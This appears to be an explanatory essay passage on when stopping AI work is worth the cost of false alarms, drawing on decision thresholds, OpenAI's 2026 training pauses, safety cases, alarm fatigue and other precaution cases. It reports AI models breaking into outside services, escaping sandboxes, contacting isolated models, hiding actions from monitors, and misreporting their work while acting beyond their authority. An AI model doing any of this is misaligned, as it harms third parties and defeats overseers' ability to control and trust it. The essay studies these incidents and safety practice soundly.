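| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with power over the matter |
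| EU Whistleblower Directive, for the AI Act since August 2026 | Workers, including contractors and former staff | Breaches of the AI Act | The employer or the authorities, and the public in limited cases |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill, not yet law) | Current and former employees and contractors | Security vulnerabilities, breaches of federal law, and failure to respond to a specific danger | Federal authorities, Congress or a supervisor |

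In 2024, OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns, which forbids retaliation. Anthropic promised the same year not to use non-disparagement agreements in ways that could discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. Such promises are useful, but each company decides for itself whether it has kept them.

SB 53 goes further than ordinary law because it covers some dangers that aren't illegal, but only catastrophic risks, which the act defines as those that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it on what they are doing about the report. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who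 qualifies for protection. A security engineer or an accountant who discovers such a danger may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers suspected lawbreaking.

Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill would clearly protect what OpenAI accused Korbak and Balesni of doing. Both are written for people who go to the authorities or their own managers, not to a researcher at another organisation. SB 53 might help Korbak and Balesni if they could show that OpenAI really dismissed them for warnings they gave inside the company, but only if the danger they described was grave enough. The employer's motive is usually the hardest part to prove, and SB 53 makes this somewhat easier. Once an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

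The EU's AI Office has run an encrypted channel for anonymous reports since November 2025. The EU's whistleblower directive protects people who report a breach. Developers of the most capable models must by law assess and reduce systemic risks, so one that ignored a serious danger might well be in breach. Workers may go public if the authorities don't act in time or if the danger is imminent. A researcher employed in San Francisco could report too, but would probably have difficulty enforcing the directive against an American employer.

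The federal bill would protect the widest range of people at American companies. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried to pass it in the Senate by unanimous consent in late September 2026. It was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* reports that a separate House draft also contains whistleblower protections, but would override state laws on model development for three years. Critics fear this would stop states from passing stronger safety rules, and the draft's effect on SB 53 would depend on the final wording. Any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

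An engineer at an outside contractor may be the first to realise that a supposedly sealed environment has an open connection. She doesn't work for the developer, so SB 53 doesn't cover her. Her employer may lose its largest customer if she speaks, and her non-disclosure agreement may forbid her to tell anyone else. The developer could help her without waiting for Congress by adding a contract term that lets the contractor's staff report safety problems directly to the evaluation team.

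## Why a false alarm can be the lesser error

When a warning reaches somebody with the power to stop the work, she has to decide how likely the danger must be to justify the delay. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, M the harm from a miss and F the harm from a false alarm. Going ahead does harm only if the danger is real, so its expected cost is pM. Stopping does harm only if there is no danger, so its expected cost is (1 − p)F. Stopping is better when

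pM > (1 − p)F, which is the same as p > F/(F + M)

If a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, then F is 1, M is 99 and the threshold is 1 per cent.

In the unchecked evaluation, M has to be the average loss from running with an open route, because most such runs do no harm. Suppose a break-in at another company would be as bad as losing 990 days of work, and one open route in ten leads to a break-in, so that M is 99 days. If holding the run loses one day, the team should hold it whenever the chance of an open route is above 1 per cent. The chance is probably higher than that, because nobody has checked the contractor's work. An hour's test from inside the network would take only an eighth of a working day, so the threshold for delaying the run to do the test is about 1 in 800.

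The formula assigns no loss to a justified stop. If the team loses the day whether or not the stop is justified, the threshold becomes F/M, or 1.01 per cent, which is almost the same.

The rule also determines how much evidence the team needs. The team should stop when the odds of danger are higher than F to M, here 1 to 99. If 1 environment in 1,000 has an open route, the odds start at 1 to 999, so the team should stop for any sign that is more than about ten times as likely with an open route as without one. A server that appears on the network diagram under two names might be enough.

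### When the figures may be wrong

The rule also guards against excess caution, because it counts both errors. If the chance of an open route is 0.5 per cent, the expected loss is 0.995 days from holding the run and 0.495 days from starting it, so holding it to be on the safe side roughly doubles the expected loss. If a miss would only spoil some test results, so that M is no larger than F, the team should start unless the danger is more likely than not.

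The case for leaning towards caution depends on the possibility that the team's figures are wrong. The table keeps F at 1 and M at 99.

| True chance of danger | Expected loss from stopping | Expected loss from starting | Lost by choosing wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 9.9 | 9 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 49.5 | 49 |
| 100% | 0 | 99 | 99 |

If p is 0, stopping loses one day, the most a needless stop can lose. If p is 0.5, going ahead loses 49 more days on average than stopping, and the difference approaches 99 as p approaches 1.

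The same asymmetry applies to a team that has set its threshold wrongly. Suppose one team stops at 0.1 per cent and another at 10 per cent, each out by a factor of ten. The strict team's worst mistake is to stop when the chance is just over 0.1 per cent, which loses 0.9 of a day. The lax team's worst mistake is to start when the chance is just under 10 per cent, which loses 9 days. Whenever two teams are out by the same factor in opposite directions, the lax team's worst mistake is larger than the strict team's by that factor.

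The strict team can still do more harm in total if it makes its small mistake much more often. If each team's losses are spread evenly across their range on a logarithmic scale, the strict team's average mistake loses about 0.6 days and the lax team's about 2.9 days. The strict team then does more harm overall only if safe evaluations are at least about five times as common as unsafe ones. That could easily be true, since most evaluations are probably safe.

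Averaging over the possibilities makes more sense than looking only at the worst case. A team that always chose the option with the smaller possible loss would stop everything for which M exceeds F, however unlikely the danger. Suppose a team's best guess is that the chance of an open route is 0.1 per cent, but it admits a 1 in 20 chance that it has misunderstood the environment and the true figure is 50 per cent. Its overall estimate should be about 2.6 per cent. Doubt raises the estimate this much because a best guess close to zero leaves far more room for error above it than below. The team would stop on the overall estimate, although it would have started on its best guess alone.

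Uncertainty about F has the opposite effect. If a false alarm is equally likely to lose 1 day or 199 days, it loses 100 days on average and the threshold rises to 50 per cent. The argument for caution is therefore strongest when the organisation can limit the time lost by stopping, for instance with a one-hour halt that ends unless the test finds something. It is much weaker for a stop of unknown length.

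### Waiting in order to learn

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher asked when it makes sense to develop a wild area that nobody could restore afterwards. They showed that people who will learn more about the area's value later have a reason to wait, even if they don't mind risk. If they preserve the area now, they can still develop it next year.

The evaluation team has a similar choice. Suppose the results are worth 10 days of work, the chance of an open route is 5 per cent and M is still 99. Starting now is worth 10 − 4.95, or about 5 days. Cancelling is worth nothing, so a manager who compares only those two options will start. But if a one-day test would show whether a route is open, waiting for the result is worth 0.95 × 10 − 1, or 8.5 days. Waiting a day without testing is worth only about 4 days, so the benefit of waiting comes entirely from what the team learns.

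Some things can be learned only by doing the work, not by waiting. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes how a model built for long tasks failed in ways that existing tests had missed and that appeared only when staff used it. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures, began to monitor whole sequences of actions and then restored limited access. Waiting longer before the initial limited use would probably not have revealed the problem, which appeared while relatively few people had access.

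The effects of delay can also be irreversible. In the 1990s the economist Charles Kolstad pointed out that money sunk into pollution control is as hard to recover as a damaged climate is to repair, so the prospect of learning more can be a reason to do less now. If slowing AI development delays a medical treatment, patients who die in the meantime don't benefit from its later approval. A careful developer that falls behind a careless one may never catch up, even if it later finds that the danger was small. Arrow and Fisher's argument therefore favours stopping only when going ahead would rule out more options than stopping would.

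### Ruin and rare disasters

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former trader who writes about risk, and four colleagues made a stronger argument in a 2014 paper on the precautionary principle. Cost-benefit analysis assumes that later gains can make up for a loss. After ruin, meaning a loss from which there is no recovery, there are no later gains. If each of n actions carries an independent chance r of ruin,

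chance of surviving them all = (1 − r)ⁿ

If each action carries a 1 in 1,000 risk of ruin, the chance of surviving 1,000 actions is 37 per cent, and the chance of surviving 5,000 is less than 1 per cent. Taleb and his colleagues would forbid such actions unless they are almost certainly safe, but only where the harm could spread worldwide and be irreversible. They leave local harm to ordinary risk management.

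Their other point is about fat tails, where a few extreme events cause much of the total harm. Imagine that the smallest incident does 1 unit of harm and that the chance of an incident doing more than x units is 1/x^1.1. Most incidents then do less than 2 units of harm, but the average is 11. Half of that average comes from incidents that do more than 1,024 units, and only 1 in 2,048 is that bad. An organisation that had been through 1,000 incidents would have a 61 per cent chance of never having seen one that bad. If it hadn't, its estimate of M, based on its own records, would be much too low, and its threshold for stopping would be much too high.

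*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) applies this reasoning to AI. It argues that the evidence for a safety claim should be stronger when the possible failure is more severe and harder to undo. Aircraft designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Navaie doesn't propose that figure for AI, because AI lacks the accident statistics and well-defined failure modes that would make it meaningful. He also accepts that no finite set of tests can establish that a general-purpose system is safe.

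That concession raises a serious problem for the ruin argument. If any chance of ruin is enough to forbid an action, the same rule may forbid stopping, because a world without a more capable AI might be less able to deal with a pandemic or a rival's dangerous system. Somebody still has to compare the two probabilities, which the argument was supposed to make unnecessary. Ruin also isn't at stake in most of what a safety organisation does. The break-in at Hugging Face was serious, but other people could investigate it and repair the damage. Taleb's reasoning applies to only a few actions, such as training a model far more capable than any before it, and doesn't justify treating every capture-the-flag test the same way.

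What people change during a pause matters more than how long it lasts. If each action still carries a 1 in 1,000 risk of ruin when work resumes, the pause has only postponed the same risks, and the organisation has a 37 per cent chance of surviving the next 1,000 actions. Reducing the risk to 1 in 10,000 raises that chance to 90 per cent.

### Why most alarms should be false

The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse explained why people feel so much unnecessary fear by comparing the body's defences to a smoke detector. People accept many false alarms over burnt toast because someone may die if the detector stays silent in a fire. Nesse argued that natural selection set the body's defences in the same way. Vomiting wastes a meal, but failing to vomit may be fatal, so a well-adjusted body will often vomit when it doesn't need to.

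His principle follows from the threshold formula. If a team should stop whenever the chance of danger is at least 1 per cent, 99 in 100 stops right at that threshold will be false alarms, and each will have been the correct decision. A manager who concludes from that record that the engineer worries too much is judging her by the wrong standard.

But a broken smoke detector also produces mostly false alarms. A record of mostly false alarms fits Nesse's principle whether the engineer is good at spotting danger or stops runs at random, so it can't show that her standard is right. The organisation has to check whether her stops include more real dangers than chance would produce. Evolution also set its thresholds through an enormous number of deaths, whereas an AI developer has only a handful of incidents to learn from. Repeated false alarms also do harm, because people take the battery out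 of a detector that goes off too often.

Nesse's argument is most useful where an alarm causes little disruption. OpenAI's 30-minute limit for disproving a severe alert is a good example. Watching for the alerts takes more resources than responding to them. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the monitoring uses extra computing power equal to roughly 20 per cent of what the monitored models use to run, although the figure varies a good deal. An alarm that halts training for two weeks is much more disruptive, and the comparison with a smoke detector does little to justify such a halt.

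### Correcting for a known bias

People under commercial pressure may underestimate danger, in which case a cautious rule would only bring them back to the right standard. If managers' estimates are typically a fifth of the true chance, a manager who stops when her estimate reaches 1 per cent is stopping when the true chance is 5 per cent. Telling her to stop at an estimate of 0.2 per cent would make her stop when the true chance is 1 per cent.

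The evidence for such a bias is reasonably good. NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle a thousand times lower than working engineers did. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, has left the company and argues that it rushes from one launch to the next without leaving enough room for care (*OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, The News International). OpenAI says it keeps strengthening its safety practices. Competition adds to the pressure. In *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Coral points out that any fast way to build something carefully can be made even faster by leaving out the care. When several developers race, the least worried one can set the pace, a problem related to the unilateralist's curse.

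A correction works only if somebody knows how large the bias is, and hardly anyone does. The bias may also differ between people in the same organisation. A product manager with a launch date probably underestimates the danger, while a researcher who joined because she fears AI may overestimate it. Just after an accident, almost everyone may overestimate it. A fixed correction that raises every estimate would make people who already overestimate the danger too cautious. A manager who knows that the rule will multiply her estimate by five could also cancel the correction by reporting a figure five times lower.

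It would be better to reduce the bias at its source, for instance by having someone without a deadline estimate the danger. Another way is to hold the senior managers in charge of a training run accountable for its safety argument and for the response to any incident, and to count this in their performance reviews. OpenAI suggested this in guidelines it published in September 2026, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026). A manager whose career would suffer from a miss has less reason to underestimate the danger, but more reason to hide a miss, as the missile officers at Malmstrom hid their mistakes.

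### Who has to prove what

Hardly anyone knows p to within a factor of ten, so it matters a great deal what an organisation does when the evidence is inconclusive. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi quotes the security researcher Sean Heelan, who said OpenAI's default position was that its training must happen and that it would try to minimise incidents. Heelan thought the default should be reversed, so that a company could train only if it guaranteed not to interfere with other businesses. Zvi would accept some damage if the company could afford it and actually paid for it, but not potentially unlimited damage.

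AI developers have been most willing to accept the burden of proof when doing so didn't stop their work. OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, sorts dangerous abilities into levels, including "High" and "Critical". In July 2025 the company treated its ChatGPT agent as High for biological risk, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice do severe harm. Anthropic had made a similar decision that May when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could no longer clearly rule out the need for them. Bloomberg Government reported that by December OpenAI was planning as though its new models could pose a High risk.

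In such cases, developers apply safeguards when they can't rule out that the model has the ability, and only evidence that it lacks the ability would lift them. A false alarm leads to some extra engineering work and some refusals of harmless requests. These burdens are small compared with the possible harm from a biological weapon, which justifies a very low threshold. But a High designation determines which safeguards a developer must add before a release and doesn't require the developer to stop.

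On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level in cyber security. It paused the parts of its work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over its hacking ability. OpenAI said it would eventually release Astra, so the open question was which safeguards the model needed.

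After further tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, concluded that the model met the Critical threshold. With the right tools and access, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Stopping work as a precaution in August was therefore correct, at least as far as Astra's abilities were concerned, but this doesn't show that Astra would have harmed anyone if the work had continued.

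OpenAI began to release the model two days later, with restrictions on its hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* includes evidence from a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the break-in at Hugging Face. That is an improvement, but a comparison with an earlier model can't show that the new one is safe enough. If Sol's chance of doing serious harm in some use was 4 per cent and the threshold was 1 per cent, a model half as likely to do harm would still be over the threshold.

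### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI also stopped some of its training and withheld a model that was nearly ready.

| What stopped | What triggered it | What was to end it | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, for two weeks in the summer | The Hugging Face break-in and the first evidence about Astra | Stronger test environments and wider monitoring | Ended |
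| OpenAI's largest planned training run | The same | Smaller runs to test behaviour and safeguards, and more evidence of alignment | Ended on 28 August |
| Training and internal use of the most capable models, from 20 September | A research model reached the internet | Attempts by other models to break out, followed by repairs | Ended on 1 October |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Deception, and actions beyond the model's authority, in internal tests | No published test | Still withheld on 18 November |

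Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and receives scores for its results. OpenAI announced the two-week pause on 18 August. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models had broken into four other services besides Hugging Face. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to more secure systems first, which was a sensible way to reduce the disruption from stopping. Many other jobs stayed on hold until engineers could move them too.

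OpenAI named the kinds of evidence it wanted for its largest run but gave no figures. It didn't say how many smaller runs had to go well or which result would have kept the largest one on hold. Without a standard fixed in advance, an outsider can't tell whether the evidence passed a test or the company judged that it had waited long enough.

OpenAI had a better test of whether its September pause was warranted. A research model had used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI then had teams of its own models try to break out of its restricted environments, and they succeeded. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the models escaped sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate with models they were supposed to be isolated from. OpenAI repaired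 the flaws, restricted its networks further and resumed training after 11 days. It published its account on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

People outside OpenAI also benefited. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, and could have let attackers run their own code on affected systems. Brotli's developers released corrected versions after OpenAI reported it. Even if the pause had been a false alarm about OpenAI's own systems, it would still have led to that fix.

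OpenAI said it found no route to the internet that its models "could trivially exploit while concealing their activity" from its monitors. This doesn't rule out routes that take effort to exploit, or routes that the monitors would notice, where safety depends on somebody reacting in time. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in the monitoring during a pilot review earlier in the year, one of which could have let models hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

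The LessWrong post *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* gives a reason to doubt that such pauses mean much. If a developer can train a model a generation ahead of Astra in a few days, it can soon make up for two lost weeks. This is a good objection to judging a pause by its length, but it doesn't apply to the repairs, which may lower the risk of every later run. Faster training also makes the repairs more urgent because there will be more runs.

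The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra was about the model, not the environment. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. She said it was also more likely to continue tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe. OpenAI hoped to train the same underlying model further and use it for later versions of GPT-6, so it may not have lost much of its work.

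Sam Altman described the decision as normal business, since users wouldn't have liked the model. Commercial pressure may have favoured caution this time, because customers don't want a product that misreports its own actions. The case is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do with a model that customers loved but its safety staff distrusted.

### Safety cases before training continues

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any reinforcement learning on their most capable models. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it can't yet make such a case as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power.

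Under the proposal, the research lead or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist would all review the case, and any of them could veto the run. This all-must-approve rule produces few misses but many false alarms. Reviewers would also hear dissenting views, including accounts of how the run might go wrong. A run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a severe alert in time. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists other measures, including records that nobody can alter and limits on how often a model may recognise that it is being tested before work must stop. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the model's later use by staff and customers.

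Engineers at Morton Thiokol had to prove that the cold made Challenger unsafe. If OpenAI applied the rule, the people who wanted to launch would have to argue that it was safe, and silence or doubt would mean no launch. This helps when M is large, because a team that knows too little would stop by default.

People may write a safety case to justify a decision they have already made, which safety engineers call "paper safety". Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, so engineers have had decades to see this happen. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) complain that most work on safety cases for AI focuses on whether a finished model is safe to release. In established industries, engineers start the case at the design stage and continue it until the system goes out of use. An aircraft engine is safe because of choices engineers made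 throughout its development, not merely because it passed its last test. OpenAI meets part of this criticism by asking for a case before training continues. But its reviewers are all senior people at the company, so they face the same competitive pressure.

Zvi thinks the list would be far better than current practice but still wouldn't amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He would also give vetoes to the board and to ordinary technical staff, and have OpenAI count an attempted escape as an incident even if a barrier stopped it. Counting attempts would make the evidence much more informative, because they are more common than successes and give an earlier sign that p is rising.

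Navaie's early figures suggest that independent checking will be the hardest part. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, he found none that cited an independent test of its main claim. The sample is tiny and he classified the papers alone, but the upper end of his margin of error is still only 28 per cent of papers.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by 18 November the company required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and from there to customers. It also trained its most capable models without live internet access. Two days earlier, it had engaged four outside assessors, partly to complement its safety cases. thezvi reports that one of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether training encouraged OpenAI's models to subvert safeguards, whether demanding tests can make them do so, whether they have tried it during internal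 use, and whether their reasoning would reveal such attempts. A safety case needs claims like these, which evidence could contradict. Apollo's six-person team has four months for the work, so it is unlikely to finish before March 2027. The training it will assess already resumed in October.

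## What too much caution costs

Holding one run for a day loses little, so a low threshold for stopping can make sense. But the total loss can be large if the same decision comes up thousands of times. Suppose, as before, that a false alarm loses 1 day and a miss loses 99, and that an organisation makes 10,000 decisions, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of danger.

go ahead every time: 10,000 × 0.0001 × 99 = 99 days

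stop every time: 10,000 × 0.9999 × 1 = 9,999 days

A miss does 99 times as much harm as a needless stop, but there are so many needless stops here that together they do about 100 times as much harm as the misses. Managers may never notice, because each stop seems to do little harm and different people order them.

Even a good screening test might not be worth using. If a test flags 80 per cent of the dangerous cases and 1 per cent of the harmless ones, about 100 days are lost to false alarms and about 20 to missed cases. That total of about 120 days is worse than the 100 or so lost by going ahead every time. If the test flagged only 1 in 1,000 harmless cases, the total would fall to about 30 days.

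One check can sometimes cover many decisions. If the 10,000 runs take place in 100 environments, a one-hour network test of each environment takes 12.5 working days in total, compared with 1,250 for a test before every run. Testing each environment once is enough only if nobody changes it between runs.

This argument assumes that danger is rare. If the true chance were 1 in 50, going ahead every time would lose 19,800 days, while stopping every time would lose only 9,800. The team in the unchecked evaluation has no evidence that open routes are as rare as 1 in 10,000, so it can't use this argument to skip its first test.

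### When every option carries a risk

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) objects to a strong form of the precautionary principle, which puts the burden of proof on anyone who creates a possible risk and demands regulation even if nobody can show that harm is likely. He argues that the principle "leads in no direction at all", because strict regulation, inaction and everything in between carry some risk, so the principle forbids them all.

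The Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* gives the example of arsenic in American drinking water. On the worst assumptions, the existing limit might have allowed more than 100 deaths a year, which seems to call for a stricter one. But a stricter limit makes water more expensive, which leaves poor households with less to spend on staying healthy.

The philosopher Daniel Steel gave a good reply in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014). He argued that the precautionary principle must be consistent, which means it can't recommend a precaution that creates a danger as serious and as plausible as the one it prevents. This rules out some precautions but not all. An hour-long network test is acceptable because it creates no danger comparable to a break-in, but a ban on testing models for dangerous abilities might not be, because developers could then release models without knowing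 what the models can do.

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that people mostly become safer by trying things and correcting their mistakes. He opposed what he called trial without error, which forbids people to try anything until it has been shown to be harmless. He gave the example of jogging, which raises a man's risk of a heart attack while he is running but lowers his overall risk if he does it regularly. A rule against the first danger would deprive him of the protection. When people can't predict dangers, Wildavsky preferred to invest in resilience, the ability to recover from surprises.

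Robert Goodin, a philosopher writing about nuclear power, had already pointed out that trial and error works only if the errors are small and people can quickly recognise and correct them. AI evaluations haven't reliably met the second condition. Anthropic took months to find the break-ins by its models, and nobody could learn from them until then. Wildavsky's argument therefore supports running more trials only once somebody is watching them closely enough to learn from the errors.

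### Precautions that nobody removes

Organisations also keep adding precautions without removing old ones. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, traces this to a problem of logic. A successful attack shows that a system was insecure, but no observation can show that a system is secure, because an attack may still come. Nobody can therefore refute the claim that every system without a particular measure is insecure. Herley mentions that he had used a password of six lower-case letters at a large online shop for 15 years without trouble, but this doesn't show that the password was secure, since someone could have guessed it the next day.

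Unneeded security measures pile up because a new attack is a reason to add one, but years without an attack are never a conclusive reason to drop one. Together, they can require more than a person can do. For example, using a different random password for every account protects the other accounts if one leaks. But someone with 100 accounts and 40-bit passwords would have to remember 4,000 bits of passwords, plus another 525 bits to match them to the accounts. Herley compares this to memorising the first 1,362 places of pi.

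Herley himself raises the best objection to his argument. A safeguard may be essential even if it has never made a visible difference, just as lifeboats make no difference to a voyage unless the ship sinks. If an attack hits one user in a million each year, researchers would have to follow millions of people for years to see whether a defence works. Herley answers that whoever proposes a measure should say under what conditions it ought to make a visible difference. If those conditions occur and the measure makes no visible difference, the organisation can drop it.

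*Guarantees in Security* (2024) proposes that security claims should improve through counterexamples, as the philosopher Karl Popper thought scientific theories do. This works for the claim that a set of measures is enough, because one successful attack refutes it. But counterexamples don't identify unnecessary measures, which is Herley's complaint.

Organisations occasionally find that a precaution helps less than they expected. Many employers used to make staff change their passwords every few months, so that a thief who had stolen an old password couldn't use it for long. In 2010 Yinqian Zhang, Fabian Monrose and Michael Reiter tested whether this worked by using old passwords from a university to try to work out the later ones. People had made such predictable changes that the researchers could do this in about three seconds for 41 per cent of the passwords they tried. In 2017 the US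 standards agency NIST advised against forced regular changes.

An evaluation team could do this with its own checks. Suppose it tests the network by hand and also has software that looks for open connections. If the software finds every connection that colleagues plant in 60 drills, it probably misses fewer than 1 in 20 connections of that kind, and the team could consider dropping the manual test. It should keep the test if it suspects real connections would look different from the planted ones.

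### Deaths after Japan's nuclear shutdown

Economists have tried to count the deaths caused by Japan's decision to shut down its nuclear reactors as a precaution. In March 2011 a tsunami hit the Fukushima Daiichi power station, and several reactors melted down. By May 2012 Japan had taken all its reactors off the grid. Power companies burned more imported coal, gas and oil instead, and electricity prices rose. Between January 2011 and December 2014 household electricity prices increased by 38 per cent in the Tokyo region but only 15 per cent in Chugoku, which had used little nuclear power.

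Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021), in *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, used these regional differences to estimate how many people died because of the higher prices. They studied 21 large cities from 2007 to 2014. They compared prices with household spending on electricity and found that a 10 per cent price rise reduced consumption by about 3 per cent two months later. They then compared hourly temperatures with monthly deaths. An extra day below freezing raised the month's death rate by about 0.7 per cent, compared with a day at 15 to 19 degrees Celsius. This increase was larger when electricity cost more, but in warm weather prices made no clear difference to deaths.

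Neidell and colleagues attribute 1,280 deaths in those cities from 2011 to 2014 to the higher prices. The cities have 28 per cent of Japan's population, so the same rate across the country would mean more than 4,500 deaths. For comparison, they cite a projection of 130 eventual deaths from the accident's radiation and an estimate of 1,232 deaths from the evacuation.

*Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), an earlier version of the paper, concluded that the shutdown had done more harm than good. The 2021 version says only that governments should take such deaths into account. The stronger conclusion didn't follow. The shutdown couldn't save anyone from an accident that had already happened, so its harm should be compared with that of the accidents it might have prevented. To save 4,500 lives in those four years, it would have had to prevent more than three accidents as deadly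 as Fukushima, which is hard to believe, or remove a 1 in 20 chance of one that would have killed 90,000. The evacuation was itself a precaution, so the 1,232 deaths can't all be attributed to too little caution.

In *Energy Saving May Kill*, He and Tanaka (2023) disagree with Neidell and colleagues about what caused the deaths. They find that higher prices explain only about 10 to 30 per cent of the fall in electricity use. The government had also run power-saving campaigns, with regional targets as high as 15 per cent, and asked households to set air conditioners no lower than 28 degrees or use fans. He and Tanaka estimate that these campaigns led to nearly 7,710 premature deaths a year, with the risk highest in summer, when Neidell and colleagues found almost no effect.

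Both studies find that people died because they used less electricity to heat or cool their homes, and both put the national total in the thousands. The size of the harm is still uncertain, as is the season in which most of it occurred. Nobody can identify the victims, because each death looks like an ordinary heart attack or heatstroke. Some of this harm came from how Japan carried out the shutdown. The government could have kept the reactors off while helping old people pay for heating and telling them to use their air conditioners.

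### Alarms and rules that people ignore

False alarms also make people slower to respond to real ones. Hospitals call this alarm fatigue. Barbara Drew and colleagues recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors in five intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days in 2013, more than 2.5 million in all. Most were silent, but each bed still had 187 audible alarms a day. When the researchers checked 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms, 89 per cent were false.

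In a 2015 study, Christopher Bonafide and colleagues reviewed video recordings of nurses in a children's hospital and found that the more unnecessary alarms a nurse had heard in the previous two hours, the longer she took to respond to the next one. This doesn't prove that the alarms slowed her down, since nurses on a busy ward may have both more alarms and less time. It isn't unreasonable to respond slowly to a device that is nearly always wrong, but whatever the reason for the delay, a patient whose alarm is real has to wait. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, received reports of 80 deaths in alarm-related incidents between 2009 and mid-2012, though some had other causes, such as alarms that somebody had switched off.

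Boston Medical Center found a partial remedy on one ward. Staff removed low-level heart alarms that required no action and upgraded the important ones so that a nurse had to respond. Audible alarms fell by 89 per cent, so nurses could hear the important ones, and the hospital reported no resulting harm to patients. However, a trial on a ward with fewer than 100 beds could easily miss a rare death.

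Rules can wear people out in a similar way. In 2008 Adam Beautement, Angela Sasse and Mike Wonham interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security policies. They concluded that each employee has a "compliance budget", a limited amount of effort they will make for the employer's benefit. Once that runs out, the employee starts looking for ways round the rules.

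Suppose an engineer will tolerate 30 minutes of security work a week, but her employer asks for 10 minutes of password changes, 15 of forms and 20 of network tests. She will probably skip something, and she may well choose the network tests because they take longest. Adding a rule can then make the organisation less safe, even if the rule is useful. Seventeen interviews aren't enough to establish how much effort anyone will tolerate, or that the effort of different tasks adds up this simply. But they are a reason for a manager who sees staff evading a rule to ask what else those people have to do before concluding that they don't care.

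### Why it can be rational to accept fraud

An online shop could prevent nearly all payment fraud by refusing every order that looked slightly odd, but it would lose many honest customers. A shop might receive 100,000 orders a year, 500 of them fraudulent, and make £10 on each honest order and lose £40 on each fraudulent one. By the threshold formula, it should refuse an order only if the chance of fraud is above 20 per cent.

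| Filter | Frauds stopped | Honest orders refused | Saved | Lost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 400 | 2,985 | £16,000 | £29,850 | −£13,850 |
| Loose | 250 | 498 | £10,000 | £4,980 | +£5,020 |

The loose filter makes money even though it lets half the fraud through, while the strict one leaves the shop worse off than having no filter, despite stopping more fraud. The title of Patrick McKenzie's 2022 essay, "The optimal amount of fraud is non-zero", sums up the payments industry's view.

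Three features of payment fraud make this reasonable. Each loss is bounded, because a thief can take only what is in the order. It is reversible, since the shop can replace the goods and the bank can refund the cardholder. It is insurable, because the losses are numerous, small and largely independent. With 500 frauds expected a year, the shop can usually predict the actual number to within about 10 per cent and include the cost in its prices. It could not do this if one flaw let a thief take every order at once.

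A bank has less reason to prevent fraud if it can leave the loss with its customers. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most customers tricked into sending money to fraudsters, up to £85,000 per claim, so the banks now have to weigh those losses themselves.

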